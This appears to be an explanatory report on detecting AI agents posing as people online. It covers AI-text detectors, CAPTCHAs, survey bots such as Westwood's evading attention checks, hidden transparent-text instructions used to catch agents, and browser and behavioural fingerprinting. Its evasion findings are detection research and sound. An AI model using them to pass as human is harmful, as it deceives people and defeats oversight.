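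Detectors flag newer text more often. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some or all of the flagged abstracts may have been written with AI, so these are not confirmed errors. The rates varied widely by subject. Pangram, for example, flagged 26.6% of the theology abstracts and 2.1% of the chemistry ones. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or the detectors may react to theologians' vocabulary, since scores rose with the share of long and academic words.

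The false positive rate also depends on which labels count as detecting AI. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text as human, AI or mixed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives among essays from before ChatGPT when only the "AI" label counted. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when its "mixed" and low-confidence labels counted too.

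### What the detectors miss

Despite these low false positive rates, a detector can still miss many AI texts. Nakajima and Mizuno sent Pangram 400 rewritten abstracts from each model version. It labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. If the forum's 100 agents wrote like GPT-5 in that test, the detector would catch about 94 of them and wrongly flag about 2 people. If they wrote like Muse-Glimmer, it would catch about 20. More than nine in ten flags would be correct in either case, so a moderator who checked only the flags would not notice the roughly 80 agents missed in the second case.

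Pangram's maker retired the tested version on 30 September 2026, and a later version may do better on Muse-Glimmer. The task was also difficult because the models were rewriting what scientists had already said. Karr and colleagues found the same pattern with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Pangram missed fewer than 3% of the new abstracts that the model wrote from the body of a paper, but 20% to 36% of the existing abstracts that it only refined.

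Products can also label the same text differently. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) took 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human, then ran them through GPTZero. The two products' labels matched on 88.2% of the articles. Of the 118 that didn't match, 108 were labelled AI by Pangram and human by GPTZero. Without knowing who wrote those articles, nobody can tell which product was wrong, but a moderator who required both products to label an article AI would have dropped more than a fifth of the articles Pangram flagged.

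General-purpose models have quickly become better at detecting AI writing. Desai and colleagues tested models on several mixtures of human and AI writing. On average, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) correctly judged who wrote the prose 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.2 (2025) reached 75% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) reached 94%. So gpt-4o-mini's failure to identify the impostors at the Texas summer camp is weak evidence of how a 2026 model would do.

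### Text that a person wrote and a model edited

There may be no correct label for the retired shopkeeper who has a chatbot tidy up her posts. In Desai and colleagues' data, any human text that has passed through a language model counts as AI prose, even if the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after heavier editing. By the first definition, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly classified 81% of AI-edited human texts, compared with 96.5% of fully AI-generated ones.

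Karr and colleagues tested how detectors treat human writing that has been polished with AI by asking Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of published abstracts and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Both detectors missed nearly all the AI text that the researchers had put through commercial software designed to disguise it. Someone who openly uses a chatbot to polish their writing may therefore be more likely to be flagged than someone who is trying to deceive. The prompt allowed more than grammar corrections, so lighter edits might be flagged less often.

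Desai and colleagues tried to separate a text's wording from its ideas (its claims, events and organisation). When a model had written up or edited a person's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed them to a person 99% of the time. It also recognised a model's ideas in 98% of the stories that people had retold in their own words, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%.

If this works on forum posts, it could help distinguish the shopkeeper from the consultant who typed one instruction in March, but it wouldn't reveal whose goal the account serves.

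### Short replies from models tuned to sound human

Documents of several hundred words are easier to classify than brief social media replies. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could classify these shorter texts. Nine openly released models wrote one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Each reply imitated a particular user or, on Bluesky, a cluster of similar users. In place of Turing's human interrogator, the team used a classifier trained on equal numbers of human and AI replies, and measured how often it classified new ones correctly.

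When the prompt included a persona description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model. The team then tried to make the replies more human. Adding ten of the user's real replies to the prompt lowered accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10. Further training on the users' messages sometimes made the model harder to detect and sometimes easier. In the best set-ups, the classifier still detected the least detectable models 75% to 85% of the time. The researchers summarise accuracy after all these efforts as 70% to 80%, and it did not fall to 50%, the level of guessing, for any model.

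The persona description alone made almost no difference to the classifier, whereas a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success with the interrogators in San Diego. The models and tasks were different, but people may also excuse a character's mistakes that a classifier would still detect. Emotional tone and the level of hostility were among the most persistent clues. After the team improved the prompts, average word length became the strongest clue.

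Replies that were harder to detect were also less similar in meaning to what the real user had said. That matters to a researcher simulating a population, but it may not matter to an operator, who only needs a reply that sounds like a person wrote it.

On the forum, a detector that was right about 80% of agents and 80% of people would flag 80 agents and 1,980 people, so 4% of its flags would be correct. A moderator would probably do worse, because Pagan and colleagues trained their classifier on output from the models they were testing. Most of the nine models were small and none was among the most capable of its time, but the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, was no harder to detect than the smaller ones.

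### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit on how well any detector could do, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The limit depends on how much human and machine text differ overall.

They measure the difference between human and machine text with total variation distance, or TV. For any property a text might have, such as containing a semicolon, the share of machine texts with that property may differ from the share of human texts with it. TV is the largest such difference, in either direction, for any property or combination of properties. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text.

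The measure of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. AUROC is also the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The limit is:

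AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

It follows from the definition of TV. Being flagged by a detector is a property of a text, so the detection rate can't exceed the false positive rate by more than TV. On the graph, the curve can't rise above a line that starts at TV on the vertical axis, climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. The area under that line is 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.2, the highest possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. If a moderator can accept a false positive rate of only 1%, a detector could then catch at most 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

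The formula doesn't give the TV between people and a current model. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV should shrink as models improve, and found that text from larger versions of GPT-2 (2019) was closer to human text than text from smaller ones. To make the calculation possible, they had to sort the vocabulary into five groups, so the result is limited evidence about whole texts.

Later detection results give an estimated minimum for TV, which must be at least the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's 97% detection rate with almost no false positives implies a TV of about 0.97 or more for the long documents in that test. Pagan and colleagues' 70% to 80% accuracy on single sentences implies at least 0.4 to 0.6. Models did not come close to the 0.2 case in either test, but an operator can choose a model and style closer to human writing than the benchmark average.

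### Why more messages help

The limit applies to whatever the detector examines at one time, which can be several messages. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a social media account usually has many posts, and that a small difference between two sources becomes clear over enough of them. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) calls the original conclusion pessimistic because it leaves out the number and length of the texts. Chakraborty and colleagues' result is consistent with the original one because they use the same formula, but with the TV between whole collections of messages, which approaches 1 as the collections grow.

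Suppose a marker, such as a way of opening a sentence, appears in 60% of an agent's messages and 40% of a person's. If this is the only difference, the total variation distance (TV) for one message is 0.2. A moderator who guesses "agent" whenever the marker appears will be right 60% of the time. With several independent messages, the moderator can count how many contain the marker and guess "agent" if more than half do. This method is right about 73% of the time with 10 messages and 85% with 25.

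With 100 messages, an agent will show the marker about 60 times and a person about 40 times, each give or take 5. The two ranges barely overlap, so the moderator will be right about 98% of the time. About 2% of people will still be wrongly flagged, the same false positive rate as the forum's original detector. With 400 messages, the error rate falls well below one in 10,000.

The more alike two sources are, the more messages it takes to tell them apart. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the sources, so halving TV requires about four times as many messages. In one experiment, they gave a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. The machine texts came from GPT-2, however, so the gain may be smaller with a current model.

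These calculations assume that each message provides new evidence, but messages on a real account share a topic, a thread and often a persona prompt. In an extreme case, 60% of agents might have a persona that always uses the marker while the rest never use it, and 40% of people might always use it while the rest never do. The marker would still appear in 60% of agents' messages overall, but after reading the first message from an account, the moderator would learn nothing from the next 99. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to messages that depend on one another and found that detection remains possible but requires more messages.

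An agent can also change accounts. If it opens a new one after every ten posts, the moderator has only ten posts for each decision and is back to 73%. Combining the posts from all the accounts would restore the evidence, but the moderator would first have to know that the same agent runs them.

Style can sometimes link texts to a writer. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users from the text alone, probably because it had seen a lot of their writing in training. That won't be true of an account an agent has just opened. The text may also reveal which company made the model that wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But many unrelated operators use the same company's models, so two accounts that use them may belong to different agents.

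Grouping accounts because they sound alike also biases the count. Suppose a moderator searches the forum for posts with the marker and collects 100 of them from ten accounts. All 100 will contain the marker whether agents or people wrote them, because the moderator selected them for it. To treat those posts as evidence about one writer, the moderator needs a reason to link the accounts that doesn't depend on the marker.

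## Can a puzzle or a task separate people from agents?

A website can set visitors a task before they register, post or buy, and judge either the answer or the way they reach it. The best-known example is the CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"), an automatic challenge meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. *Using Aesthetic Judgements to Distinguish between Humans and Computers* (2017) points out that the judge in a CAPTCHA is a computer, whereas in Turing's game it is a person. A site can therefore test every visitor cheaply, provided its software can mark answers to a puzzle that other software can't solve.

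### From distorted letters to a silent score

Early CAPTCHAs separated people from software with distorted text. The program picked a few letters at random, bent and blurred them, and had the visitor type them. It could easily check the reply because it had chosen the letters, but reading them from the picture was very hard for the software of the time. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) noted that some programs already specialised in reading distorted text, so sites had to keep making it harder. Every extra distortion also made the letters harder for people to read.

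Sites then switched to pictures and asked visitors to click every tile that contained a certain object. Software learned to do that too. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) cites solvers that read more than 94% of text CAPTCHAs and one that solved image puzzles with 70% accuracy.

Many sites now set no puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 runs in the background and gives each visit a score from 0 to 1, based on signals from the browser and the visitor's behaviour. By default, a site accepts scores above 0.5. Cloudflare's Turnstile checks the browser and shows the visitor at most a tick box. hCaptcha still sets puzzles, but it can also run in the background and step in only when a visitor seems likely to be a bot.

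Ousat and colleagues searched the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found one of four major CAPTCHA services on 35,786 of them. Of those sites, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3, 25% used the older reCAPTCHA v2, which can show image puzzles, 5% used Turnstile, and 3% used hCaptcha. The search missed many of these checks because sites usually put them on sign-up and payment pages.

### How many agents get through

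In *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, Proof of Human (formerly Roundtable) compared five systems meant to detect bots without troubling people. It ran 150 automated sessions against each system, divided equally among simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents. The systems caught between 33% and 87% of the sessions. The company's own product caught the most, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, while Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro caught the fewest.

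Proof of Human sells one of the five systems, so it benefits when the others do badly. The overall rates also combine agents with much simpler bots, so they don't show how many agents each system caught. The company did not test the systems on people, so the results include no false positive rates, and a system that blocked everybody would have scored 100%.

Results like these depend heavily on the set-up. reCAPTCHA v3 did fairly well in the benchmark, but Roundtable claimed in *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, after a test with OpenAI's Operator, that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect agents that use real browsers. For hCaptcha, the benchmark counted a session as caught if a puzzle appeared and the agent didn't solve it. Many agents refused to try, though most could easily solve the puzzles when they did. Such refusals reflect the policy of the agent's maker,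 and someone running an agent can choose a more willing one.

Ousat and colleagues at Florida International University independently tested several agents, giving each 20 attempts to log in to test sites. Turnstile let several through, while reCAPTCHA v3 stopped most. Only one agent, which ran as an extension in a person's ordinary Chrome browser, passed reCAPTCHA v3 consistently. Two commercial agents with built-in puzzle solvers got past hCaptcha, but others recognised the puzzle and failed it. Research the team cites suggests that they failed because models often describe the right object but click just outside it.

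In further experiments, the same agent could fail all 20 runs with one browser set-up and pass nearly all of them with another. The history of the browser and account changed reCAPTCHA v3's result, so the score partly measures the history an agent has borrowed from a person.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports a test by the research recruitment site Prolific in which people averaged a reCAPTCHA score of 0.98 and agents averaged 0.69. The default threshold of 0.5 would accept a visitor with the agents' average score. Raising the threshold to 0.9 caught 96% of agents but also flagged 7% of people. On the forum with 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are agents, that setting would flag 96 agents and 693 people, so only 12% of the flagged accounts would be agents.

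### Paying somebody else to solve it

If an agent can't solve a puzzle, its operator can send the puzzle to a paid service, which returns the answer within seconds or minutes. Some services employ people, some use software and some use both. Ousat and colleagues tested seven, which charged between $0.10 and $5 per thousand solutions. All seven solved reCAPTCHA v2 in all 100 trials, and the six that offered Turnstile solved it in all 100 too. Only two accepted hCaptcha puzzles. On the hardest setting, one solved every puzzle and the other solved 58%.

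Against reCAPTCHA v3, the seven services succeeded only 23% of the time on average, and three never succeeded. A score for the whole visit is harder to buy than a puzzle answer, because the score depends on the browser used for the visit, while a puzzle answer works no matter who supplies it.

A correct answer to a puzzle shows only that someone or something could solve it at that moment. The solver may be a paid worker in another country who never saw the site, and the answer doesn't show who will use the account afterwards. The price of paid solving doesn't deter much either. If all 100 agents on the forum had to pass one puzzle each to register, their operators would pay 50 cents in total at the most expensive rate.

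hCaptcha (2026) defends its puzzles on different grounds, arguing that they raise an attacker's costs and slow attacks down. That is plausible for somebody who needs millions of attempts, such as a thief trying stolen passwords. It is much less relevant to five fake neighbours who register once and then post for months.

### Judging how the visitor solves the task

A person and an AI agent can reach the same answer in different ways. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) propose telling them apart by how they reach an answer instead of by the answer itself. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human.

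Their method relies on habits and limits that psychologists have measured in people for decades. When people repeat a list of digits, for example, they tend to remember the beginning and end better than the middle. They find it harder to tell whether two shapes are the same or mirror images when one has been turned further. In a card game, they may stay with a deck after a win and switch after a loss. These patterns partly reflect the limits of human memory and attention, which a language model need not share.

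The researchers gave 30 short tasks, each lasting less than a minute, to people recruited through Prolific, and kept the data from 97 of them. They also collected 150 complete runs from agents, 50 each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The agents received screenshots and returned commands, which software turned into clicks and key presses. For each task, the researchers recorded a result, such as the number of correct answers, and several process measures, such as how often the player changed decks after a loss. They trained one classifier on the results and another on the process measures.

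People's and agents' results did not differ significantly on 13 of the 30 tasks. Two of the tasks were image CAPTCHAs, on which agents did as well as people but clicked the tiles in a different pattern. The table gives the classifiers' average AUROC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen agent above a randomly chosen person.

| Tasks | Results only | Process measures |
|---|---|---|
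| 13 with similar results | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 17 with different results | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The advantage of process over results is generally smaller than the top row suggests. Rmus and colleagues chose the tasks in that row because the results were similar, so a classifier that saw only results was bound to do little better than guessing. Across all 30 tasks, classifiers scored 0.77 from results alone and about 0.87 from process. They were also trained and tested on the same three models, and a new model might behave differently.

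An AUROC of 0.88 isn't enough for a site with few agents. If the scores of people and agents followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 2% of people would catch about 35% of agents. On the forum, that would be 35 correct alarms and 198 false ones. Combining several tasks should work better but would make the test longer.

Agents can also learn the human patterns. Rmus and colleagues tested this on three tasks that they could present as text. Their classifier labeled at most 20% of the commercial models' runs as human, compared with 44% for Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on more than 10 million human choices in psychology experiments. The team then trained open models to match the process measures, and the classifier labeled 66% of their runs as human on average, and 90.5% for the largest model. The average fell to 39% on measures left out of the training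 and to 20% on a different task. A site that keeps its tasks and measures secret and changes them often would therefore be harder to fool than one that uses a fixed set.

### Agents that fill in surveys

Online surveys are a good setting for comparing these tests. Researchers pay strangers for answers, which gives people a motive to cheat, and many surveys already contain questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents.

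Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that completes surveys by itself. One part reads each page, including pictures and videos, and enters the answers. The other part, OpenAI's o4-mini (2025), generates the answers. For each survey, it is given a persona with an age, income, education and home state, and it uses a record of earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. Answering as an 88-year-old woman, the agent reported having three children but spending no time at children's sports, because her children had grown up. The software also paused as if to read, moved the mouse, and made and corrected typing mistakes.

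The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions such as "select 'strongly agree' to show that you are reading". Westwood also asked respondents to type 17 if they were human and the first five digits of pi if they were a language model, and the agent typed 17 every time. It had more trouble seeming ignorant. When asked for the capitals of all 50 American states, it got 74.8% right, a score Westwood calls unrealistically high, although personas with the least schooling got only 30%.

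The study won a prize from its journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, argued that Westwood had overstated the case and mixed up separate risks. He had shown that an agent could pass, but his experiments couldn't show how many agents were taking surveys.

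### Which survey checks work

For *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 tests into one survey and first gave it to 211 people in person, so that they knew every answer came from a human. Several tests were useless because more than 16% of these people failed them, and others because agents passed them as easily as people did.

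Five tests remained. One checked for typing that was too fast or too even, too few keystrokes, or suspicious pasting. Another was a "reverse shibboleth", a question that a language model can answer but hardly any people can. Two hid instructions in transparent text, which a person would not see but an agent reading the page's code might obey. The last was reCAPTCHA v3. The team treated anyone who failed at least one test as a possible agent.

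| Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 37.0% | 41.0% |

These percentages probably include some people as well as agents. On Prolific, 12 of 200 respondents failed, and a false positive rate of 2.4% would account for about five of them. The true rate may be higher, since the team chose the five tests partly because few of these same 211 people failed them. People at home may also paste answers or look things up. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open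 question. Even large numbers of strange answers may come from people. A researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* found that suspected bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the fee. On MTurk, though, the 41% failure rate is far higher than the in-person error rate could explain.

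The five tests caught every run by ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus when these commercial agents worked alone. They caught only two-thirds of Atlas's runs when a person helped it, although a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure. Independent experts who had not seen the survey then built six agents to evade detection, and the tests caught all six. A seventh agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, evaded detection every time. Its designer did not try to evade reCAPTCHA.

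That last agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the fee was $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents are probably rare because they lose money. That argument holds for people who want the fee, but someone who wanted to sway a poll could generate a thousand responses for about $6,200, and running a model may get cheaper.

Prolific has published better results for its own product. Gordon, who works there, compared seven methods on 125 people and 125 surveys completed by five agents, one of which Prolific had built to avoid detection. The company's "bot authenticity check" caught every agent and flagged none of the people. This is a vendor's claim about a method it keeps private, and a test on 125 people can't rule out a false positive rate of about 2%. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* gives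 the same result with 124 people.

Gordon's figures for the other methods are more useful, because Prolific has less to gain from them. Mouse tracking caught 94% of agents and flagged 4% of people. Attention checks caught only 32% of agents and flagged 14% of people. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed these checks to catch inattention, so the result is unsurprising. Reverse shibboleths did little better than guessing, but a question of the same type was the second most effective test in Zhang and colleagues' survey. Prolific's agents often admitted that they didn't know the answer, so the result depends heavily on the question and on what the agent is told to hide.

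Other tasks may have the same weakness. In *Initial Attempts to Detect or Screen Out AI Responses Prove Elusive* (2026), a laboratory that studies eating disorders and body image found that ChatGPT agents did not behave exactly as people did in video tasks, online games, open-ended questions and reCAPTCHA. But Westwood's agent handled video by transcribing the sound and describing a still picture every three seconds, so a video question that stops a commercial agent may not stop one built for surveys.

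Some researchers can avoid the problem by interviewing people face to face. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that two long-running American surveys do this, which makes fake respondents practically impossible. Such interviews cost much more than an online panel, and a forum can't use them.

### Who pays for harder tests

A test that stops more agents usually stops more people too. Gordon's survey included three visual illusions chosen because AI systems see them differently from people. No agent passed all three, but 29% of the people failed at least one. At that rate, the test would wrongly flag 2,871 people on the forum.

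Those people were experienced survey-takers with high approval ratings. A blind visitor can't solve a picture puzzle at all. Sites have offered spoken puzzles instead, but Ousat and colleagues cite work in which ordinary speech recognition software solved them. A site can't reserve spoken puzzles for blind visitors without asking them to prove that they are blind, so any bot can choose them too.

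Silent scoring removes the puzzle but may cause the same problem less visibly. Someone who dictates answers produces few keystrokes, and someone who navigates with a keyboard or a switch hardly moves the mouse. A screen reader would normally read aloud the transparent text in Zhang and colleagues' survey, so a blind participant might do as it says. Cognitive tests carry a similar risk for people whose memory or attention differs from the average, because Rmus and colleagues define human behaviour by what their 97 participants did.

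An overall false positive rate can hide this. If one person in a hundred used a screen reader and a test flagged every one of them, the rate would rise by at most one percentage point. A site that checked only the overall rate could miss that it had shut out every member who used a screen reader.

### Proving that a visitor is an agent

Some sites want visits from AI agents, for instance those that shop for people, but not from simple scripts that flood them with junk. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes a reverse CAPTCHA for such sites, in which a visitor must show that a language model is taking part.

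The site's software picks facts at random, such as names and quantities, and inserts them into a long report written from a template. It then asks a question that requires the visitor to find and combine several facts. The software can compute the answer from the facts it picked, just as the early CAPTCHA program already had its letters, but the visitor has to understand the text. Eight language models, mostly small and cheap ones from 2026, answered 96.5% of the questions correctly on average, with scores from 85% to 100%. A script that matched keywords got 21%, and one that looked for fixed phrases got 4%.

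The keyword script's score of 21% is a weakness if the site allows repeated attempts, because with five independent tries the script would pass at least once about 69% of the time. Xu and Li suggest discarding questions that simple scripts can answer. They also acknowledge that an operator could use a model to pass the test and then let a script do the rest, spreading the small cost of one answer over many requests.

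The test doesn't exclude people either. The reports run to about 820 words. A person could read them in three or four minutes, while a model answered within seconds. *aCAPTCHA* (2026), an earlier proposal, sets a time limit that people can't meet. Even then, a person could paste the question into a chatbot and send back its reply. Passing shows that a model took part, but not whether a person was directing it. An agent trying to pose as a person can also decline to take the test.

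## Can an agent be recognised by how it uses a browser?

Opening a web page always sends the site some data. Fingerprinting identifies a visitor by the combined traces of its network, browser and behaviour. Most visitors never notice it, and it doesn't depend on a test that they could refuse or pass to somebody else.

### What one visit leaves behind

When a visitor opens the residents' forum, the site receives their IP address, the number to which it sends the page. Public registers show which organisation holds an address, so the site's operator can usually tell a data centre from a home internet provider. An agent that runs in its maker's cloud often connects from a data centre, while an agent on the user's own computer has the same address as the user.

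Before a page loads, the browser and the site use a protocol called TLS to set up an encrypted connection. The browser starts by sending a list of the encryption methods and options it supports. This list differs between programs, and a tool called JA4 condenses it into a short code that the site can compare with known codes.

The browser then sends an HTTP request for the page, with headers that give its name and version, the user's language and what triggered the request. These headers can contradict one another. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that 89% of requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent, combined headers in ways that no real browser would.

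A script on a web page can read details of the visitor's computer, such as the screen size, the fonts and the number of processor cores. Wang and colleagues had seven agents book flights and shop on a mock website. They found that ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 cores and a single font, Calibri. It sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

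The script can also record mouse movements, key presses and scrolling. In the same experiment, the agents' pointers always jumped straight to each button instead of travelling across the page. Three agents pasted their text, and three typed it with average gaps of about 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys. Claude for Chrome normally filled in a field without pressing any keys. The human volunteers typed far more slowly and unevenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

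### How a classifier combines the traces

Software turns each session into a row of numbers. Wang and colleagues used 418 numbers describing the browser and 50 describing behaviour. A decision tree then sorts the sessions using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pointer moved between clicks and whether the average gap between keys was under 20 milliseconds. The software picks the questions that best separate sessions whose source is already known.

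A single decision tree makes many mistakes, so researchers combine many trees. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a different sample of the data, and the most common prediction is used. In XGBoost, another common method, each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

Three of the 2026 studies used such classifiers to identify the source of each session, which is harder than telling whether it was human. Wang and colleagues compared their agents with 56 undergraduates, who did each task three times on their own computers. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six agents and six simpler tools to decoy websites and analysed 1,383 visits (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). Kang and colleagues sent six agents through seven pages, 30 times each, and compared them with 30 people and three ordinary crawlers. Their agents ran on 2026 models, including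 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores. A score of 1 means that the classifier matched every session to its correct source.

| Traces used | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | – | 0.54 | – |
| TLS connection | – | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| HTTP headers | – | counted with browser | 0.79 |
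| Browser | 0.82 | 0.93 | – |
| Timing of requests | – | – | 0.85 |
| Mouse, keyboard and scrolling | 0.999 | – | 1.00 |
| All traces recorded | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Weak traces can be much stronger when combined. In Fayolle and colleagues' data, the IP address and the TLS connection together scored 0.79, because each distinguished some visitors that the other could not. Using both, the classifier identified every cloud agent correctly. It still mixed up the agents running on the researchers' own computers, because they shared an IP address and often a TLS code.

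Behaviour was the strongest single source of evidence wherever researchers recorded it. In Kang and colleagues' test, the connections and headers of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were so alike that the classifier never correctly identified Gemini from either, but it could tell all three apart by their mouse and keyboard use. The classifier identifies the agent software, not the person or company running it.

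### Agents that passed every barrier

Fayolle and colleagues also tested whether seven existing defences, alone and in two combinations, would stop the agents on their decoy sites. The defences included published requests for bots to stay away, CAPTCHAs, Cloudflare's free bot controls, and a "proof of work", which makes the visitor's computer do a calculation before the page opens. An agent passed if it reached the page and correctly submitted a short form.

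OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), got past every defence. Claude for Chrome did slightly worse with Claude Opus 4.5, which found the right spot on one CAPTCHA but failed to click it. Most other agents failed against at least one defence used alone, and each combination of defences stopped several of them.

Nevertheless, the classifier could tell all the agents from people and from one another. It only had to match each visit to a list of known tools, and it had plenty of labelled examples of each. A barrier, by contrast, has to turn away unwanted visitors without annoying customers, so its maker may let doubtful visitors in.

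The researchers' network addresses may also have helped the agents. Cloudflare's bot controls let through even the simplest download scripts, which identified themselves by name. Fayolle and colleagues think this was because the visits came from university addresses with a good reputation, so the same agents might be blocked more often from other addresses.

Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between what a product blocked and what a classifier could recognise. Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents they tested, Manus, which identifies itself to Cloudflare. The researchers' own classifier recognised all seven, but it had the advantage of being trained on those agents. They didn't test Cloudflare's paid products.

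### Stealth that backfired

Some agents offer a "stealth" mode meant to hide them, but in Fayolle and colleagues' tests it often made them easier to detect. BrowserUse's cloud version passed reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's bot controls in its ordinary mode, but failed both in stealth mode. The stealth version connected from data-centre addresses with a poor reputation, while the ordinary version mostly didn't.

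Crawl4AI's stealth mode altered some of the details it sent, producing combinations that people's browsers rarely send. It reported its notification permission as "default", which isn't a standard value for that setting. An alteration like this can be easier to spot than the original, because a site can compare what the visitor reports in different places.

Crawl4AI's stealth mode had mixed results. It failed two defences that its ordinary mode had passed, but it passed Cloudflare's bot controls, which had stopped the ordinary mode. The finding covers two products as they were in early 2026, and their makers can correct the contradictions. It is good evidence that a "stealth" label means little by itself, but weaker evidence about carefully built disguises, because the test included none.

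### Two labels or three

A classifier with only the labels "human" and "bot" must give an AI agent one of them. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested how such classifiers label AI agents. They trained four classifiers on human and bot sessions, then gave them 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a widely used program for automating browsers.

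| Classifier with two labels | Agent sessions labelled human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a more complex neural network | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0.0% |

The researchers then added a third label, "agent", and trained classifiers on examples of people, bots and agents. In 30 runs, using three types of classifier and different samples of the data, the classifiers missed no agents and never labelled a person or a bot as an agent.

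Choudhary and colleagues conclude that two labels can't represent three kinds of visitor. A site does need a third label if it wants to treat agents differently from other bots, for example by sending a shopping assistant to a page designed for it. But the third label doesn't fully explain the improvement, because only the classifiers with three labels had seen agents in training. The researchers acknowledge that a classifier trained to count agents as bots would label them as bots. Even with only two labels, XGBoost caught every agent.

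They call XGBoost's success brittle because it relied on things missing from the agents' sessions, such as mouse movements before a click. But the classifiers with three labels relied on much the same missing signals. A detector may simply need recent examples of the agents it is supposed to catch.

### Signs of automation, not of thought

Choudhary and colleagues designed four measures to detect agents by their rhythm, because they expected a pause while the model computes its next steps, followed by a rapid burst of actions. They found that they could drop all four measures without missing an agent.

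A classifier recognised every agent without a false alarm using two measures, how often mouse movements were recorded and how much the length of clicks varied. People move a mouse continuously and hold the button down for slightly different times, while the browser automation tool Playwright sends few movements and very uniform clicks. The classifier caught all 524 sessions even when the team replayed cursor paths recorded from real people. Among classifiers that used a single measure, the only one that caught every agent also labelled every human session as an agent.

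So the detector recognises the software that operates the browser, not the language model that decides what to do. A Playwright script with no AI would probably leave the same traces. The study couldn't test this because the researchers generated the bots' measurements at random, from ranges they considered realistic, instead of recording real programs.

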